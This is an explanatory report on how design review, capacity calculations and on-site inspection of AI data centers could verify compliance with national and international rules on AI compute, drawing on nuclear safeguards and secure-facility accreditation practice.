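# Design review and inspection of data center equipment for verifying rules on AI compute

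## What is installed in an AI data center, and what would a compliance scheme have to check?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialized chips for training and running AI models. The chips and the processing they do are called AI compute. Compute is easier to find and count than data or software because a handful of firms make the chips, and large numbers of chips need a lot of power and cooling. Several governments have written rules about compute, and design review and inspection are two ways to check whether a data center follows them. In a design review, an outside party studies plans, drawings, parts lists and specifications to learn what a facility or device can do. In an inspection, people visit the site and compare the installed equipment with what its owner declared.

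The early rules made no use of either. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training). A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that both regimes, like the UK's voluntary one, relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

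That may be enough for a company that broadly wants to comply, but it would not be enough between rival states. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. They concede that the political will does not exist. If that changed, each side would want proof that the other was complying.

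Any such scheme involves two parties. The operator, called the prover in technical papers, is the party whose facility is being examined, and may be a company acting together with its government. The verifier is the party that wants proof of compliance, which could be a rival state, a regulator or an international body. Most of the literature focuses on the hard case, in which the operator has a state's resources and intends to cheat.

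### A walk through the building

The running example is an invented facility with 100,000 accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a worldwide count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the example holds about half a percent of the total. If the facility uses 72-GPU racks (steel cabinets of equipment) from NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, it has about 1,390 of them. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists the following quantities of parts for one such rack model, the GB200.

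| Component | In one rack | In the example facility (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 100,000 |
| General-purpose processors (CPUs) | 36 | 50,000 |
| Compute trays (the servers) | 18 | 25,000 |
| Switch trays joining the rack's accelerators | 9 | 12,500 |
| Adapters for the network between racks | 72 | 100,000 |
| Local drives | 90 | 125,000 |
| Power shelves | 8 | 11,100 |

A site of this size may have its own substation, which takes in power at 230 to 500 kilovolts, with transformers that step the voltage down in stages before it reaches the hall. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* projects that AI racks will draw 150 to 400 kilowatts each, or 210 to 560 megawatts for all the racks in the example. The size of the electrical plant limits how much compute the site could run, but it is weaker evidence of how much the site does run. One extra rack would add only 0.07% to the load.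 AMD also advises builders to leave room for growth, so spare capacity has an innocent explanation. And because the site has batteries and generators, a meter on the grid connection does not capture all the power the racks use.

Cooling equipment gives similar information. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a rack comes out as heat, and at these densities air alone cannot carry it away. Metal plates with coolant running through them sit on the hottest chips and remove 60% to 80% of a rack's heat, by AMD's figures, while air removes the rest. Every rack of accelerators therefore needs pipes as well as cables, and an inspector can follow a coolant pipe that disappears through a wall. This is easier in halls built on a concrete slab, where cables and pipes run overhead in view, than in older halls, where a raised floor conceals power and network cables. AMD recommends slabs for dense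 AI equipment, partly because of the weight.

Inside the rack, the working unit is the compute tray, a flat server that slides out. It holds four accelerators, two CPUs that feed them, network adapters and drives. It is hard to tell much about the hardware from outside the rack or tray, because cold plates cover the chips and two generations can share a layout. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, now in full production, contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs like its predecessor, so counting racks would give the number of GPUs but not their generation.

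NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes four separate networks that serve these racks. NVLink joins the 72 accelerators within one rack. The cluster interconnect joins accelerators in different racks. An access network links the servers to storage and to the rest of the site, and a management network lets staff configure everything. Engineers call traffic between compute trays east–west and traffic between the cluster and external resources north–south. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* and most of the writing on verification use the terms this way.

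The cluster interconnect matters most when the concern is training. To train a large model, thousands of accelerators work on one job and constantly exchange intermediate results, which takes fast links between racks. Answering users' requests needs far less communication between racks, so the wiring shows what the accelerators could do together. The GB200 has one 400-gigabit-per-second interconnect adapter per accelerator, which makes 100,000 cables in the example before counting those between switches. With so many cables, a few dozen extra fibres leading to an undeclared room would not stand out in a cable tray.

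The management network is slower and easier to overlook. It connects the baseboard management controllers, which are small computers mounted in the servers and switches. They keep running when the main processors are off and can restart a machine, read its sensors or replace its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device). Going by the parts list, a rack has about 50 management ports on its trays and power shelves, so the facility has some 70,000. NVIDIA keeps this network physically apart from ordinary users. The network can give a verifier useful inventory data, but an operator could also use it to alter thousands of machines remotely.

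The core pod, in NVIDIA's terms, is separate from the accelerator racks and contains control servers, general-purpose servers, shared storage, and an edge cluster with firewalls that connects the site to outside networks. The general-purpose servers are worth checking because accelerators also come as cards that fit into ordinary servers. The layout is also informative. NVIDIA's reference design groups accelerators into pods of up to 1,152 and allows 64 pods, or 73,728 accelerators. The example site has more than that, so its plans would have to show either two linked installations or the operator's own design, and the verifier would want to know which.

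Storage holds models and data. The local drives in the example hold around 430 petabytes, not counting the shared storage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up one terabyte, so someone could carry three such models out of the building on a single pocket-sized 3.84-terabyte drive. Verification proposals concentrate on chips partly because stored data and algorithms take up too little physical space for anyone to account for them by looking.

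The edge cluster is the narrowest point for data traffic in the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose to record a fingerprint of all the data that crosses it, using network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic in a cable. They designed the scheme for facilities of about 100,000 accelerators. The scheme assumes that every wire between the cluster and the outside passes through the tapped point. They leave to others the physical monitoring needed to rule out secret communication devices, which must be done through design review and inspection.

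### Four kinds of rule

What a verifier has to look for depends on what the rule forbids, and rules on AI compute come in at least four kinds.

Some rules restrict where chips can be and who can own them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an older NVIDIA accelerator; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) US export controls on advanced chips are rules of this kind that are already in force. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking compliance with them by having inspectors visit data centers abroad and compare the chips' serial numbers with those the company reported to the US Bureau of Industry and Security. This requires a record of which chips should be at each site.

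Other rules limit how much compute a site may have. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts a data center as a violation if it exceeds an agreed limit on computing capacity or networking. Measured computing capacity depends on the precision of the arithmetic. NVIDIA rates its GB300 rack at 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and at twice that in 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. The old US reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second therefore corresponds to about 139 of these racks at the 8-bit rating, or 70 at the 4-bit rating. A limit on the number of chips avoids this ambiguity but gives operators a reason to replace slow chips with fast ones.

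A third group of rules covers workloads, the computing jobs themselves. An agreement might require a licence for training above a set size, forbid certain training data, or require safety tests before a model goes into wide use. Size limits are low relative to what modern equipment can do. If the example site consists of GB300 racks and a training job achieves a fifth of their peak 8-bit rating (an assumption), the site performs 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second and crosses the 10²⁴ threshold in under an hour and a half. A single rack would take 80 days.

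Finally, a rule may set security requirements, for example that model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) must not leave the site, or that only named staff can reach the management network. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give a reason to include such terms in an agreement between states. Many policies require the verifier to know about every running copy of a model, which is more feasible if the weights cannot leave a closely watched data center. However, most verification proposals treat general cybersecurity as outside their scope, and it is the least developed of the four kinds of rule.

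### Three sources of evidence

A design review shows what a data center's design makes possible, but not what the operator later installs. The drawings show how many racks the power and cooling could support, where cables enter, and which rooms have no stated purpose. A verifier can do much of the review before the site opens, when changes still cost little. In a related practice called design information verification, nuclear inspectors check a facility's declared design against the building itself.

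Scher and Thiergart judge that states could begin physical inspections immediately, with inspectors counting chips and setting up security cameras, whereas most of the technical alternatives need years of development. However, inspectors need access to the data halls, and their observations show what was there on the day of the visit, which can change after they leave.

Continuous monitoring, with cameras, tamper-evident seals, network taps and power meters, covers the time between visits. It is the only one of these sources that provides much information about how the computing hardware is used. Power metering has the best recent numbers. In a typical large training run, the accelerators compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre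 Power*, built a detector that tracks this cycle even as its speed changes. On simulated data, with a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs against a background of ordinary user requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

They then tried eight disguises. Only one, varying the amount of work in each cycle by extreme amounts, did much to defeat the detector. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. These figures fill a gap, since Ansari had noted earlier in the year that nobody had published false-alarm rates for this kind of metering. However, they come from a model of a data center's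 power, not from measurements at a large site. The detector also responds to any job with a similar rhythm, so an alarm justifies further inquiry but does not prove that training took place.

None of the three is enough by itself. A clamp on a power cable measures the electricity drawn by the racks on that cable, and the verifier knows which racks those are from studying the drawings and tracing the cable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise combines site visits with containment and surveillance, satellite imagery and sampling.

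### From the goals of verification to claims about a site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework that later technical work, including that of Cankaya and colleagues, builds on. Organisations first report confidentially which large clusters (those with thousands of high-end AI chips) they own and what they use them for. An operator that wants to break the rules then has four options. It can lie about what a declared job was, describe the job truthfully and hope that nobody notices the violation, run unreported jobs at a declared site, or use a cluster that the verifier does not know about.

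To rule out these options, the verifier has to establish that declared uses are described accurately and obey the rules, that known data centers have no large undeclared uses, and that no hidden clusters exist. If all three hold, a large violation is possible only as the sum of several small ones. A rational cheater picks the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a scheme that catches 95% of false descriptions but only 20% of hidden clusters has roughly a 20% chance of catching one.

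Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem differently, into misuse of monitored chips, new chips that never enter monitoring, and existing chips that stay hidden. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Checks on declared equipment do little about hidden sites elsewhere, but they can address a hidden cluster inside a known data center, which Baker and colleagues include in the goal of finding hidden compute.

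The equipment matters most for full accounting. The idea is simple bookkeeping. Multiply the number of accelerators by the hours in the period, subtract the hours that declared jobs took and the hours that the chips verifiably stood idle, and what remains is unexplained:

unexplained chip-hours = (accelerators × hours) − declared use − verified idle time

In the example, a 30-day month contains 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the verifier's count misses 1% of the accelerators, an error that would be trivial in a commercial stocktake. That is 1,000 accelerators, or about 14 racks, and it leaves 720,000 chip-hours a month unaccounted for. With the GB300 and the earlier one-fifth assumption, those hours amount to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP every month, five times the proposed ceiling for a single training run.

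The bookkeeping therefore depends on a set of more basic claims about the site, and a compliance scheme would have to check each of them:

1. The declared equipment is present.
2. Nothing else is present.
3. Each device is what the operator says it is.
4. The verifier knows every connection.
5. The monitoring devices are correctly installed.
6. Nothing has changed since the last visit.

A compliance scheme would have to check that declared equipment is present, even though an operator is unlikely to exaggerate its holdings to someone who wants to limit them. If 500 of the declared accelerators are missing, they may be running in a building nobody monitors, while the paperwork at the declared site still looks correct.

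Confirming that a facility has no undeclared equipment is harder than confirming that the declared racks are there. An inspector can find declared racks by going to where they should be, but ruling out anything else means accounting for all the space, including storerooms, the area under a raised floor and the servers that supposedly contain only CPUs. The margin for error is small, because one surplus rack is only 0.07% of the example facility but holds more than four times the number of chips that the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitoring.

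Identity covers both a device's model and its condition. A tray might contain faster chips than its label lists, or a genuine accelerator might run altered firmware. Identity also matters when checking whether declared uses are compliant, because some schemes rely on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity or the software it runs. An inspector can trust that statement only if the chip itself is trustworthy.

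Connections include power feeds and data links. An unknown data link can carry results out without passing through the taps, or connect the declared accelerators to undeclared ones next door. An unknown power feed can run racks that no meter covers. Monitoring devices come next because they have all of these dependencies and must also be attached to the right cables, since even an accurate meter on the wrong cable measures the wrong thing.

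The last claim is that nothing has changed over time. Technicians at a site with 25,000 compute trays constantly replace parts, so in practice this has to mean that every change leaves a record the verifier can check.

### Which rules need which claims

Not every rule needs all six. The table shows roughly how the demands differ.

| Claim | Location and ownership | Amount of compute at a site | Workloads | Security |
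|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared equipment is present | Essential | Minor; a shortfall does not breach a cap | Essential; missing chips may run elsewhere | For the required safeguards |
| Nothing else is present | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential; includes hidden transmitters |
| Each device is what the operator says | Essential; identity of each chip | Essential; model and speed | Essential; also firmware | Essential; also firmware |
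| Verifier knows every connection | Minor | If the limit covers networking or linked buildings | Essential | Essential |
| Monitoring devices are correctly installed | If cameras or seals replace recounts | If cameras or seals replace recounts | Essential | If the rule relies on them |
| Nothing has changed since the last visit | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |

The first rule to consider is a cap on the number of chips. If the example facility is permitted exactly 100,000 accelerators, the verifier has to check that it has no more than that. In the design review, the verifier works out how many racks the halls, feeders and coolant loops could serve, and where any racks beyond the declared 1,390 might stand. Inspectors then count the racks, open a sample of trays and check that servers listed as storage are storage. If the cap is on computing power, the verifier must also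 establish which generation of chip is inside, because racks of different generations can each hold 72 chips. After the inspection, cameras or seals where equipment enters would help the verifier notice additions.

Under a cap, connections matter only for defining a site. Baker and colleagues treat chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, and under that definition a fibre link to the building next door could put the operator over its limit. The verifier never needs to know what the accelerators are computing, so the operator's code, data and models can stay private. This makes a cap the much easier rule to accept and check.

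If the same facility may answer users' requests but has no licence to train, even a flawless inventory would not show whether the operator was complying, because the same accelerators can do both jobs. The verifier needs other evidence, and the physical claims help it gather and interpret that evidence. The accelerator count supplies the total for the bookkeeping, and the map of connections shows where the taps and meters must go. Device identity lets the verifier work out how much computing an hour of chip time represents, and the absence of changes lets it apply today's findings to last month's readings.

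Somebody must also test the declared jobs, for instance by re-running random portions of them on trusted machines, because a physical inspection of the equipment cannot verify them. A power meter helps if the site has no permission to train at all. If the site has a licence for one training run and secretly conducts another, the verifier cannot tell from fluctuations in power use which run is licensed.

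Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of accelerators, which would make part of this problem checkable by physical inspection again. Each group might have 128 chips, with fast links to one another and only a slow link to everything outside. The slow link could carry the text that users send and receive, but would be too slow for the data that accelerators exchange in training. The example data center would be divided into about 780 such groups. An inspector could then check cables and switches without access to any code, and Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes. The limit would not stop a small training run inside one group. It would also become less effective as engineers learn to train models over slower links, which Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties for verification.

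## What can a review of the facility's design show?

The closest working model for a design review of AI data centers is design information verification, which the IAEA has practised at nuclear facilities for decades. Much of its value comes from when it takes place.

### How nuclear inspectors verify a design

According to the IAEA's (2014) guide for governments, a state sends the agency preliminary design information when it decides to build a nuclear facility. It sends drawings, process maps and equipment specifications later, while contractors are still preparing the site. Early reporting was one of several measures that the agency's board approved between 1991 and 1993 to strengthen safeguards (IAEA, 2013), after the agency had failed to notice Iraq's secret nuclear facilities.

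The information goes on a standard form, the design information questionnaire. According to a companion IAEA guide, the questionnaire covers the general layout; the form, location and flow of nuclear material; any features that affect accounting or surveillance; and the operator's procedures for taking inventory. For enrichment plants, inspectors also use the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* as their checklist.

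IAEA analysts then study the documents to work out where to take measurements, where to put cameras and seals, and how a state might misuse the plant. They also draw up an essential equipment list, which names the items that determine what the facility can do. The state has to tell the agency before changing any of them. A data center's list might include transformers, coolant pumps and the switches at the edge of the network.

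Site visits begin early too. Inspectors may photograph the moulds for walls and floors before builders pour the concrete, because what runs inside is very hard to check afterwards. They may also go to the supplier to see equipment that will be inaccessible once installed. Later they walk through the building with the plans and look for features that the drawings omit. They can measure rooms with laser range finders and map pipework with 3D scanners. They can go beyond the points they visit in routine inspections, including into rooms with no nuclear material. Sensitive photographs can stay at the facility under IAEA seal.

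The checks continue, typically once a year, until the agency confirms that the facility has closed for good. Inspectors also return before, during or after planned modifications. In one of the IAEA's examples, an operator was adding storage ponds to a spent fuel store while fuel remained in the old ones. After studying the drawings, the agency asked how it could verify that nobody had cut new openings into the building. The operator put up a temporary wall, but a crane parked near it blocked the surveillance cameras' view, so inspectors had to compare the store's visible dimensions with the design instead. Inspectors would face the same difficulty at an AI campus that runs some halls while it builds others.

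Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require an operator that repurposes a nuclear facility to submit three reports: a preliminary design as soon as it decides on the change, the final design at least 200 days before work starts, and the design as built.

### Hidden rooms and undeclared cables

Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for AI data centers, to help ensure that nobody builds one with hidden rooms for undeclared accelerators. They see these checks as a supplement to more robust methods, such as network taps and whistleblower programmes.

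Baker gave more detail in an earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). An operator could hide chips at a declared site among the declared ones, in an area that supposedly has none, or in a secret room, or could move them around during an inspection. Design verification mainly addresses secret rooms, with help from satellites and simple video or audio equipment that detects construction. It can also assign every room a declared function, so that accelerators in a storeroom are clearly a discrepancy. Inspectors have to rely on chip counts and exit checks to detect the other ways of hiding chips.

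Baker's proposals concern rooms, but cables need the same treatment. The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose work only if they cover every link to the outside, so someone has to count those links, first in the drawings and then in the building.

A data center verifier would depend more on drawings than nuclear inspectors do. Centrifuges that enrich uranium release particles that inspectors can detect, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. But a hidden cluster needs a lot of electricity and cooling, which have to reach it through equipment that someone designed and installed.

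### What each document can prove

The IAEA asks for floor layouts, process diagrams and the capacity of equipment. A reviewer of a data center would want roughly the following.

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plans | Which rooms exist and what each is for; whether the inside dimensions add up to the outside ones | Whether the operator uses a room as labelled |
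| Electrical diagrams | The largest load each transformer and feeder can carry; which rooms have a heavy supply | How much of the capacity is in use |
| Cooling capacity and pipe drawings | The most heat the plant can remove; where coolant pipes end | Air-cooled accelerators in ordinary server rooms |
| Rack maps | The position and declared model of each rack; empty positions | What is inside each rack |
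| Cable schedules (lists of cables and their endpoints) | Every declared link; where taps have to go | Cables missing from the schedule |
| Parts lists | Quantities and ratings, for comparison with the drawings | Equipment from other purchases; altered devices |

Reviewers can learn the most by comparing the documents with one another. For example, the floor plan might label a room as storage, while the electrical diagram shows a 2-megawatt feeder going there and the cooling drawings show a coolant pipe. Two megawatts is enough to power about 1,000 accelerators. The operator could falsify all three documents, but contractors and suppliers would still have their own copies. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' documentation to find hidden data centers, and it should help find hidden rooms as well.

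The example facility has about 100,000 interconnect cables, so nobody would check its cable schedule by hand. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes scripts that automate this kind of check. The engineers generated a list of every planned link, port by port, and compared it with the output of a command that maps the devices on a live network. The scripts flagged wrong, missing and broken links and gave instructions for fixing them. But the engineers wanted to catch honest mistakes, and an operator trying to deceive a verifier could falsify the output because it controls the switches that respond to the command. A cable on a separate network would not appear in the output.

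Standard designs would make the reviewer's job easier. *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Meta have published a shared specification for the power, cooling and physical layout of large AI sites. NVIDIA has also released the designs of its Vera Rubin racks and compute trays. Developers now often repeat one prototype many times across a campus, according to *Commissioning & Performance Validation*, guidance from ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating and cooling. A reviewer could study the prototype once and then focus on where each building differs from it.

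### A capacity check on the example facility

The electrical drawings give an upper bound on how many accelerators the site can run:

maximum accelerators = accelerators per rack × site power ÷ (power per rack × overhead factor)

The overhead factor is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the racks. The example assumes a factor of 1.2, meaning that cooling and electrical losses add 20%, and racks that draw 132 kilowatts each. Its 1,389 racks draw 183 megawatts, so the whole site needs about 220 megawatts. If the drawings show that the site can supply 250 megawatts, the remaining 30 megawatts could power 189 more racks, or about 13,600 undeclared accelerators.

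This result depends heavily on the type of rack. Mitchell reports that NVIDIA's current architecture, which the Vera Rubin generation uses, supports racks of up to 250 kilowatts, though many racks will draw less. If all of the example's racks drew the full 250 kilowatts, the facility would need 417 megawatts. A 250-megawatt site could then run only 60,000 of the 100,000 declared accelerators, and the reviewer would want to know where the other 40,000 were.

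The table shows how the answer for a 250-megawatt site changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Accelerators the site could run | Difference from the declared 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 132 kW racks, overhead 1.2 | 113,600 | 13,600 more |
| 132 kW racks, overhead 1.1 | 124,000 | 24,000 more |
| The same racks limited to 80% of their power, overhead 1.2 | 142,000 | 42,000 more |
| 250 kW racks, overhead 1.2 | 60,000 | 40,000 fewer |
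| 132 kW racks, overhead 1.2, with a duplicate 250 MW of electrical equipment also in use | 227,000 | 127,000 more |

The last row covers redundancy, the duplicate electrical equipment that data centers often install so that one failure does not stop the computers. If each of two sets of transformers can carry the full 250 megawatts, their ratings add up to 500, but half of that is normally in reserve. An operator willing to give up its backup could run far more chips if it could get the electricity. The grid connection may limit it to 250 megawatts, and running backup generators all the time would take a conspicuous amount of fuel. The reviewer should therefore find the point between the grid and the racks that can carry the least power, rather than add up the ratings of everything on site.

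Cooling capacity gives a separate bound. The declared racks produce 183 megawatts of heat. By AMD's figures, liquid would carry away 60% to 80% of that, or 110 to 147 megawatts. If the pumps and pipes can handle much more, the operator should be able to explain why.

Honest operators have spare capacity too, so a verifier could ask the operator to declare every empty rack position and leave its power and coolant disconnected. Filling the position would then take visible work. The spare capacity would remain, but inspectors would know where to look for changes.

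Differences between chip generations make the bound even less precise. If the operator builds the site for 1,389 racks at 250 kilowatts and then installs 132-kilowatt racks, the same 417 megawatts could run about 189,000 accelerators, as long as there is floor space. If the operator instead installs chips that do more work per watt, the number of chips stays within the bound while the amount of compute grows. Scher and Thiergart also expect that AI chips will be too easy to hide among other computing equipment. NVIDIA's new CPU rack uses the same rack architecture as its accelerator racks, so a position that the rack map reserves for CPUs might suit accelerators just as well.

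Even under the first set of assumptions, the capacity check could not enforce a strict cap by itself, because the uncertainty in the overhead factor is far larger than the load of one extra rack. The check can still expose large discrepancies and guide the search. Those 189 surplus racks would need floor space, feeders and coolant, so the drawings narrow down where they could be before inspectors arrive.

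### Approving the plans, then the building

The US government already approves secure rooms based on plans and inspections. Its intelligence agencies handle some of their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets uniform requirements for SCIFs in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*.

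According to a training presentation from the military engineers' society SAME (2024), a site security manager seeking approval fills in checklists before construction and sends them, with floor plans, to an accrediting official. That official often sends the electronic emissions checklist to a specialist. The US Navy's engineering command, NAVFAC (2022), also lists a construction security plan among the documents. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, a facility that lost its accreditation less than a year ago may regain it under the original standards, but only after a review of updated documents and an inspection.

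*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) applies parts of ICD 705 to AI data centers. The draft standard aims to protect AI models from the most capable state attackers. It requires protected rooms to have a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling that openings for air, power and fire suppression do not weaken. It prohibits wireless devices and allows windows only where safety codes require them. Such a building would be easier for a verifier to review than an ordinary data hall because it has fewer routes in and out.

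But the company's own chief security officer or site security manager grants the accreditation, and a rival government would have no reason to rely on that. The draft also calls for dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody can learn about the computing by analysing the power line. Depending on its design, this equipment might smooth out the regular pattern in power use that Kimpson and colleagues use to detect training. A verifier would therefore want its meters between the conditioning equipment and the racks, which is much easier to arrange before the electrical system is built.

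Commercial data centers have a similar system for reliability. The Uptime Institute rates sites in tiers and issues separate certificates for design documents and for the constructed facility. An owner must get the design certificate first, according to Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification*. The facility certificate reflects the equipment in place during a site visit and the results of performance tests. According to the institute's *Award Terms and Conditions*, it remains valid only until the owner modifies the facility, including its capacity components or distribution paths.

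Some companies exploited the gap between the two certificates. Stansberry (2015), in *Data center design goals and certification of proven achievement are not the same*, published Uptime's response after Nevada's attorney general questioned the provider ViaWest. A complaint accused ViaWest of advertising a Las Vegas site as Tier IV without having built it to that standard. Uptime declined to discuss individual projects but acknowledged that companies had gamed its certification for marketing. Since January 2014, its design certificates have expired after two years, and it can revoke them for wilful misrepresentation.

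An AI agreement could borrow both rules, making approval of plans provisional and ending a building's approval when its electrical or cooling equipment changes. It would need different tests, because a verifier enforcing a cap needs evidence that a site has no extra equipment. Uptime's clients have little reason to provide that evidence, since they want to prove that their sites have enough equipment to keep running, and extra equipment does them no harm.

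### Sites that start without a finished design

A design review works best on a finished design, which AI developers often do not have. ASHRAE reports that they start construction with partially completed documents, then face pressure to revise them as manufacturers release new technical information. This often limits what the project's own commissioning agent, the engineer who oversees testing of the building's systems, can achieve by reviewing the design. An outside verifier with less access would probably achieve even less.

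The IAEA responds by starting discussions earlier. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) describes how the agency advises designers and equipment suppliers on taking inspection into account from the outset. The agency's 2014 guide also recommends regular schedule updates and hold points, which are milestones where the state and the agency carry out a comprehensive review. Long notice periods would suit AI construction poorly because, according to ASHRAE, one phase of a campus often follows another by only a few months. A 200-day wait like the one in the UK draft could last longer than the gap between phases.

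Commissioning offers more practical checkpoints. ASHRAE describes five levels:

1. Engineers test equipment at the factory. A verifier could record its ratings and serial numbers there.
2. They confirm delivery and installation on site, which would let the verifier match the equipment to the drawings.
3. They check that individual components are ready to start.
4. They test how each system performs under various conditions.
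5. They test all the systems together, including how they respond to failures.

Data from the last two levels would be especially useful to a verifier, because measured capacity and overhead could replace the assumptions in the calculation above. The failure tests would also show how much of the equipment is really backup.

A verifier would have difficulty keeping up with the pace of commissioning. Builders used to hand over large parts of a data center at once, with quiet periods between some of the commissioning levels. ASHRAE now suggests smaller blocks and faster testing, and recommends having specialists on site every day of commissioning. The verifier might need people there just as often. ASHRAE also advises against continuing work until someone has received and reviewed the test reports, so the verifier could base its own approval on the same reports without adding a separate stop.

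### What a survey of an existing building could recover

Existing AI data centers were built without such a review. SCIFs are a partial precedent for handling older buildings. The trade association SIA (2026) reports that in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence gave all SCIFs in the United States until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705, which dates from 2010. An AI agreement could set a similar deadline for operators to submit drawings of their existing sites, but the verifier would then need to check the drawings against an as-built survey, which measures the building as it stands.

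In such a survey, laser scans would show the dimensions of every accessible room, and a gap between those and the building's outside dimensions could reveal a concealed space. Engineers could trace feeders and coolant pipes from the plant rooms to the racks and back, read the ratings on transformers and pumps, and lift raised-floor tiles. They could map the network with a script like the one the Slim Fly engineers used. Any commissioning records the operator kept would give the capacity measured before the site opened, but the verifier would have to consider whether anyone had altered them.

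The survey could not easily reveal what lies inside concrete or underground, which is why the IAEA photographs the moulds before the concrete is poured. This may not matter much for hidden clusters. A thousand undeclared accelerators would fill 14 racks and, with cooling, need about 2.2 megawatts. The racks might fit in a modest room, but their power cables and coolant pipes would be bulky and would have to connect somewhere to equipment that surveyors can see.

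A hidden optical fibre is much harder to find. It is only a few millimetres thick, uses almost no power, and could run through a duct that the builders sealed years ago. A verifier could not rule one out without opening the structure. Inspectors could still look for the fibre's ends by checking the ports on switches and servers, because a fibre is useful only when it connects to a device.

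## How would inspectors confirm that the declared chips are there?

The drawings for the example facility show where about 1,390 racks should stand, but not whether those racks hold 100,000 accelerators. Inspectors would have to take an inventory to find out. Ordinary businesses do this every year, and most of their method would work in a data center. The main difference is that inspectors would also have to check whether the chips are genuine, which a shop's auditors rarely have to do with its goods.

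### The inspection procedure

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald set out a fairly detailed four-step plan for inspecting a data center abroad under US export controls. The inspectors could come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, or from auditing firms, if the US government creates a system to accredit them.

The operator first sends documents that include the export licence, a statement of how it will use the chips, an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, and logs of what arrived and when. It also sends the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the inspectors. For the example facility, the inventory would have 100,000 lines, each placing one accelerator in a particular tray and rack. Before travelling, inspectors could compare the inventory with the rack map from the design review.

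On site, the inspectors count the chips, check the serial numbers of a random sample in person, and look through the operator's asset databases. They photograph the equipment they have checked, with the time and location embedded in each picture, and take screenshots of the matching inventory records. Finally, they write a report that lists the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations, and what should happen next.

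Cold plates cover the accelerators, so the serial number an inspector can easily read is the one on a label outside the tray. To read a marking on the chip itself, a technician would have to take the tray out of service and remove the plate. The alternative is to query the chip electronically for its identity.

Inspectors should sample in two directions, as stocktakers usually do. They can check for missing chips by picking lines from the inventory and looking for the chips listed. That method would never turn up undeclared chips, because they aren't in the inventory, so inspectors should also pick trays on the floor and check that the inventory lists them.

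If inspectors take a week to go from hall to hall, the operator would have time to move trays from halls they have checked into halls they have not yet reached. To guard against this, inspectors could put temporary seals on each hall after checking it, or select each hall's sample only on arrival and check it the same day.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest tracing a random sample of chips through the paperwork, from the manufacturer to the exporter, the recipient and the data center. Invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts should agree. They rate its effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and because many small resellers handle chips after the first sale. Tracing would still help under an international agreement if the manufacturer gave its sales records directly to the verifier, since the operator could not edit them.

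### Records to count against

BIS can use licence applications and export filings to work out which chips should be at a site, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record what exporters have shipped over the years, which may differ from what is at the site today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

Under the Data Center Validated End User programme, the US government approves particular data centers abroad in advance, so exporters can send them controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The approved sites must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald treated these duties as current in September 2026 and suggested that BIS could extend them to other recipients.

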